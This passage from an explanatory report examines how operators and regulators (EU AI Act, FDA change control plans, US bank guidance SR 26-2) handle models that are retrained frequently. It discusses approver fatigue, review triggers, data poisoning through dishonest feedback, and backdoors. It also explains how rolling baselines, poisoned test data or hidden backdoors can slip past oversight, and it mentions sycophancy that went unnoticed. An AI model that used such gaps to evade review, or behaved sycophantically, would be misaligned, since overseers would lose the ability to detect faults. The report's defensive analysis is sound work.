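Repetition is a bigger problem than working hours. If one release in 500 has a serious fault, approvers will see one about every 15 weeks. Someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.8% of the time, so their past decisions won't show whether they are paying attention.

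People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports a similar complaint from David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He says the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replies that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. But speed can't fully explain poor decisions, because GPT-4o had only five major updates in about a year and the company still gave too little weight to its testers' doubts about one of them.

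People's time is better spent approving the rules and the exceptions. This works only if exceptions are rare. Suppose the release service has 20 independent triggers for human review, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any release. About 18% of releases will go to a person, or six a week. If the chance per trigger is 0.1%, there will be about two false alarms every three weeks, and people can examine each one properly. However, less sensitive triggers may miss smaller attacks.

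Rules also miss problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy. People should therefore choose one routine release at random each week, use it for several hours, and compare it with a version from months earlier. This would rarely catch a fault confined to a single release. Gradual poisoning is easier to catch because its effects persist, so later samples will probably contain them. Someone still has to notice them.

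The operator can also test the approvers. Every few weeks, the test owner could submit a checkpoint with a known fault. The release service would refuse to deploy it whatever the approver decides. If approvers miss most of these faults, their approval is a formality and the operator should redesign the process.

If there are still more exceptions than people can examine, the operator should release less often, though this would lose some of the benefit of training on fresh user reactions. One compromise is to give each new checkpoint to a randomly chosen 1% of users, train on their reactions, and release a reviewed version to everyone else once a week. But each account in the test group would then have 100 times as much influence on training as it would if everyone took part, so the operator would need stricter limits on what each account can contribute.

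## What regulators require of models that keep changing

A company can decide for itself how to approve most model updates, but some products also need a regulator's approval or a formal assessment before anyone may sell them. If the model in such a product keeps changing, the rules must specify which updates need a new approval or assessment. The European Union's AI Act, US medical device rules and US bank guidance each do this differently. Of the three, only the AI Act has a binding rule that names data poisoning.

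Many frequently retrained models fall outside all of these rules. A coding assistant such as Composer isn't a medical device or a bank's risk model, and programming isn't among the uses that the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The Act's strictest requirements for products on the market apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. They also include AI used in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

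Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (normally the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements, often without outside approval. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the only Annex III systems that outside assessment bodies currently deal with are those that use biometrics, so a company that makes a recruitment tool, for example, assesses its own product.

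That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another delay.

A type of system on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the requirements unless its provider significantly changes the design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change. A retrained model has new weights but may have the same code, inputs and purpose, so a provider could argue that the design is the same after years of updates. This gives providers a reason to launch before that date.

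### Feedback loops and poisoning in Article 15

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment tool might learn only from the careers of people it recommended, so its training data would contain no evidence of mistakes about the people it rejected. The rule applies whether or not anyone intended harm.

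A separate paragraph requires the system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, and to model poisoning, which here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. A backdoored base model, like those in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, would be an example of model poisoning.

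It is less clear how the rule applies to dishonest feedback. Users have permission to vote on a model's answers, so a provider might argue that a dishonest voter isn't an "unauthorised" third party. But permission to vote probably doesn't include permission to manipulate the training data, which the Act expressly treats as an attack. No court has had to decide this, because the requirement doesn't apply yet.

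The Omnibus left Article 15 unchanged, but a system now counts as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements under the Omnibus if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The duty to deal with feedback loops remains.

### When retraining becomes a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

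Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. Changes that go beyond the limits in that assessment can still count as one.

Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. One of his examples is a personnel department that periodically retrains a recruitment tool on the latest 12 months of applications. Retraining may slightly shift the tool's performance between demographic groups. Schnurr says the initial assessment determines whether this is a substantial modification. If the provider planned for the retraining and set a limit on differences between groups, an update within that limit should need no new assessment. If the provider never considered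 retraining, the same shift could require one.

Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. A plan that allowed any "retraining on new data" would exempt almost every update. An authority could object, however, that the provider hadn't determined the changes in advance.

The Act has no explicit rule for adding up small changes. But the definition refers back to the initial assessment, which can serve as a fixed baseline if the provider committed to a minimum accuracy in it. A commitment that limited only the accuracy lost per update would have the same weakness as a rolling baseline.

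Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the European Commission body preparing guidance on these rules, could consider requiring periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. He warns that these reviews would add to companies' compliance costs. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. It has to cover the origin of the training data, any changes planned in advance, cybersecurity measures, and dated and signed test reports. The Act doesn't specifically require a hash of every checkpoint or an account identifier for every training example. A provider could therefore have acceptable documentation and still be unable to trace 200 dishonest votes.

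Providers also have to monitor their systems after release. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Slow changes would be easier to find if the template included a comparison with the originally assessed version.

### Modifying a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Since August 2025, these rules have required documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but not approval before each update. A company that modifies another company's model may also become a provider under the rules.

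According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification, so it has to document its changes and new training data but not the whole model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold.

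If a company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original developer used, it should use a substitute threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields. This is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

The threshold applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines. OpenAI's repeated updates to GPT-4o would therefore all count as the same model. Cursor, which further trained Kimi K2.5, would have to compare the computing power it used for that training with the threshold.

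Suppose a company makes 100 updates to another developer's model, each using 0.4% of the original computing power. No single update comes close to the threshold, but together they use 40%, which is over it. The FAQ gives no rule for adding them up. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the European Commission says each case needs its own assessment. The Commission could therefore decide to treat the series as one modification, and a company can't tell in advance whether it would.

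Computing power is also a poor measure of poisoning. Training on Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents took almost no computing power because they were such a small part of the training text. The threshold helps decide who must document a model, but it can't measure how far the model's behaviour has changed.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including adversarial testing and protecting the model and its infrastructure. The FAQ doesn't mention poisoned feedback, but a thorough risk assessment should cover it if the provider trains on users' reactions.

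### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain future changes at the same time as the device. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make these changes without applying again each time.

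The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued an updated version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. A plan has three parts, which the FDA calls the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. The first describes the planned changes, the second gives the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and the third assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

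One of Schnurr's hypothetical cases shows how such a plan might work, although he uses it to discuss EU law. A hospital uses a program, System A, to estimate patients' risk of major complications or of death within 30 days, so that doctors can plan operations. Its maker recalibrates the model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The maker had declared this kind of update in a change control plan. The table gives invented examples of what an FDA-style plan for System A might contain.

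| Part of the plan | Possible entry for System A |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Recalibrate the model up to four times a year on recent patients, without changing its inputs or purpose |
| Modification protocol | Use records from at least ten hospitals, keep the test patients separate, and release the update only if accuracy is no lower than in the authorised version for any age group |
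| Impact assessment | A score that is too low could lead to less cautious care; explain how the tests would reveal this, and consider the combined effect of several recalibrations |

An update that meets these conditions needs no new application. If the maker wanted System A to recommend anaesthetic doses as well, it would have to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover a new purpose.

Even an update that follows the plan can cause problems in other systems. In Schnurr's case, another company's program, System C, monitors patients after surgery and sets its alarm thresholds partly from System A's scores. It allows larger changes in a low-risk patient's vital signs before raising an alarm. After the update, System A's scores reflect a different group of patients, so System C may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A good plan for System A would require its maker to warn the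 makers of connected systems before each update.

The FDA's approach partly accounts for cumulative change. The impact assessment should compare the modified device with the original and describe the combined effect of all planned modifications. But this assessment comes before the updates, so the protocol also has to detect any unexpected decline as it happens. The protocol in the table would detect one because it compares every update with the authorised version.

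The manufacturer has to record each change and the test results in its quality system. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA also added a section on version control to the final guidance. Hospitals need to know which version produced a particular score, especially if the manufacturer later withdraws an update.

Change control plans mainly address safety and effectiveness. The FDA covers attackers in its cybersecurity guidance, and a separate January 2025 draft on AI devices lists data poisoning among the threats. A manufacturer can still include protections against attackers in its plan, for example by limiting how many records come from one hospital. It should also take test cases from sources that can't influence the training data.

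### Bank guidance after SR 11-7

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and look for money laundering. From 2011, US regulators expected them to follow SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The guidance said banks should validate material changes to their models and review every model at least once a year.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several other documents the regulators withdrew at the same time, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

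The new guidance does not set a minimum frequency for reviews or a size above which an update requires fresh validation. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. After that, the timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. In an urgent case, a bank can use a model before validation is complete, but it should pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

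This flexibility suits a model that changes weekly, because a full validation every week would be impractical. But it leaves the bank to decide when many small changes add up to a large one. The guidance tells banks to consider risk "in aggregate", which mainly means the combined risk of different models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions. That would help if one dishonest supplier provided data for several models, but it doesn't measure how much a single model has changed over 100 updates.

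Ongoing monitoring could reveal a gradual decline in a model's performance, since banks compare its predictions with what later happens. In lending, though, outcomes take a long time to appear. If it takes a year to find out which borrowers fall behind on their payments, a model updated weekly will have gone through 52 versions by then.

SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model and have enough authority to get it changed. These experts might notice suspicious data, but the guidance doesn't mention data poisoning or specifically recommend looking for an attacker.

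The guidance also describes the records that banks usually keep, including an inventory of models in use or development and documentation that can help the bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The guidance doesn't require a separate record for each version of a model or specify how long banks should keep their records.

The guidance on model risk is not enforceable in itself. The Federal Reserve says that banks won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, although regulators can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to ask for public comments on how banks use AI models, including generative AI and AI agents. Until they issue something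 more specific, a bank that retrains a chatbot on customers' feedback has to design its own controls.

### One model and 100 small updates

Suppose a company develops a non-generative model that estimates risk from people's records. The company uses the same design in a loan-scoring system for the EU, a surgical-risk device for US hospitals and a loan-scoring system for a large US bank. All three go into use in January 2028, and each receives one update a week for 100 weeks.

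At first, the model identifies 90% of high-risk cases. A dishonest data supplier then labels some high-risk cases as low-risk, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points, to 80% after 100 updates. The table compares two possible safeguards, a fixed minimum of 88% and a rule that no update may lower the rate by more than 0.5 percentage points.

| Stage | Loan scoring in the EU | US hospital device | Loan scoring at a US bank |
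|---|---|---|---|
| Updates 1 to 20 (down to 88%) | No new assessment if the provider planned and documented these changes | No new application if the authorised plan covers them | The bank decides how much validation to do |
| Update 21, with the fixed minimum | Probably a substantial modification, because it goes beyond the assessed limits | Fails the protocol, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan | Breaks the bank's own limit, so the bank considers correcting or rebuilding the model |
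| Update 100, with only the half-point rule | The system may no longer be accurate enough to comply, but no single update has exceeded the limit | Every update has passed, although the FDA might have refused to authorise such a plan | Monitoring may reveal the decline once enough borrowers have missed payments |

The fixed minimum catches the decline after 21 weeks in all three cases and the half-point rule never does, so the choice of baseline matters more here than the choice of regulator. The FDA is the most likely of the three regulators to influence the baseline, because it reviews the plan before the updates begin. The EU provider and the bank would mostly set their own limits.

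Even the fixed minimum could fail if the dishonest supplier also provided the test data, because the model's mistakes might then count as correct answers.

The EU result also depends on the launch date. If the loan-scoring system had gone on sale in November 2027, just before the high-risk requirements applied, the provider might never have had to do an initial assessment. The 100 updates would bring the system under the requirements only if they significantly changed its design.

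If the supplier planted a backdoor instead, the measured rate could stay at 90% through every update. The test results would then not trigger fresh approval under any of the three sets of rules. Article 15 would still require the EU provider to take appropriate measures against poisoning. But the provider assesses its own loan-scoring system, so an authority might not examine those measures until someone had discovered the backdoor.
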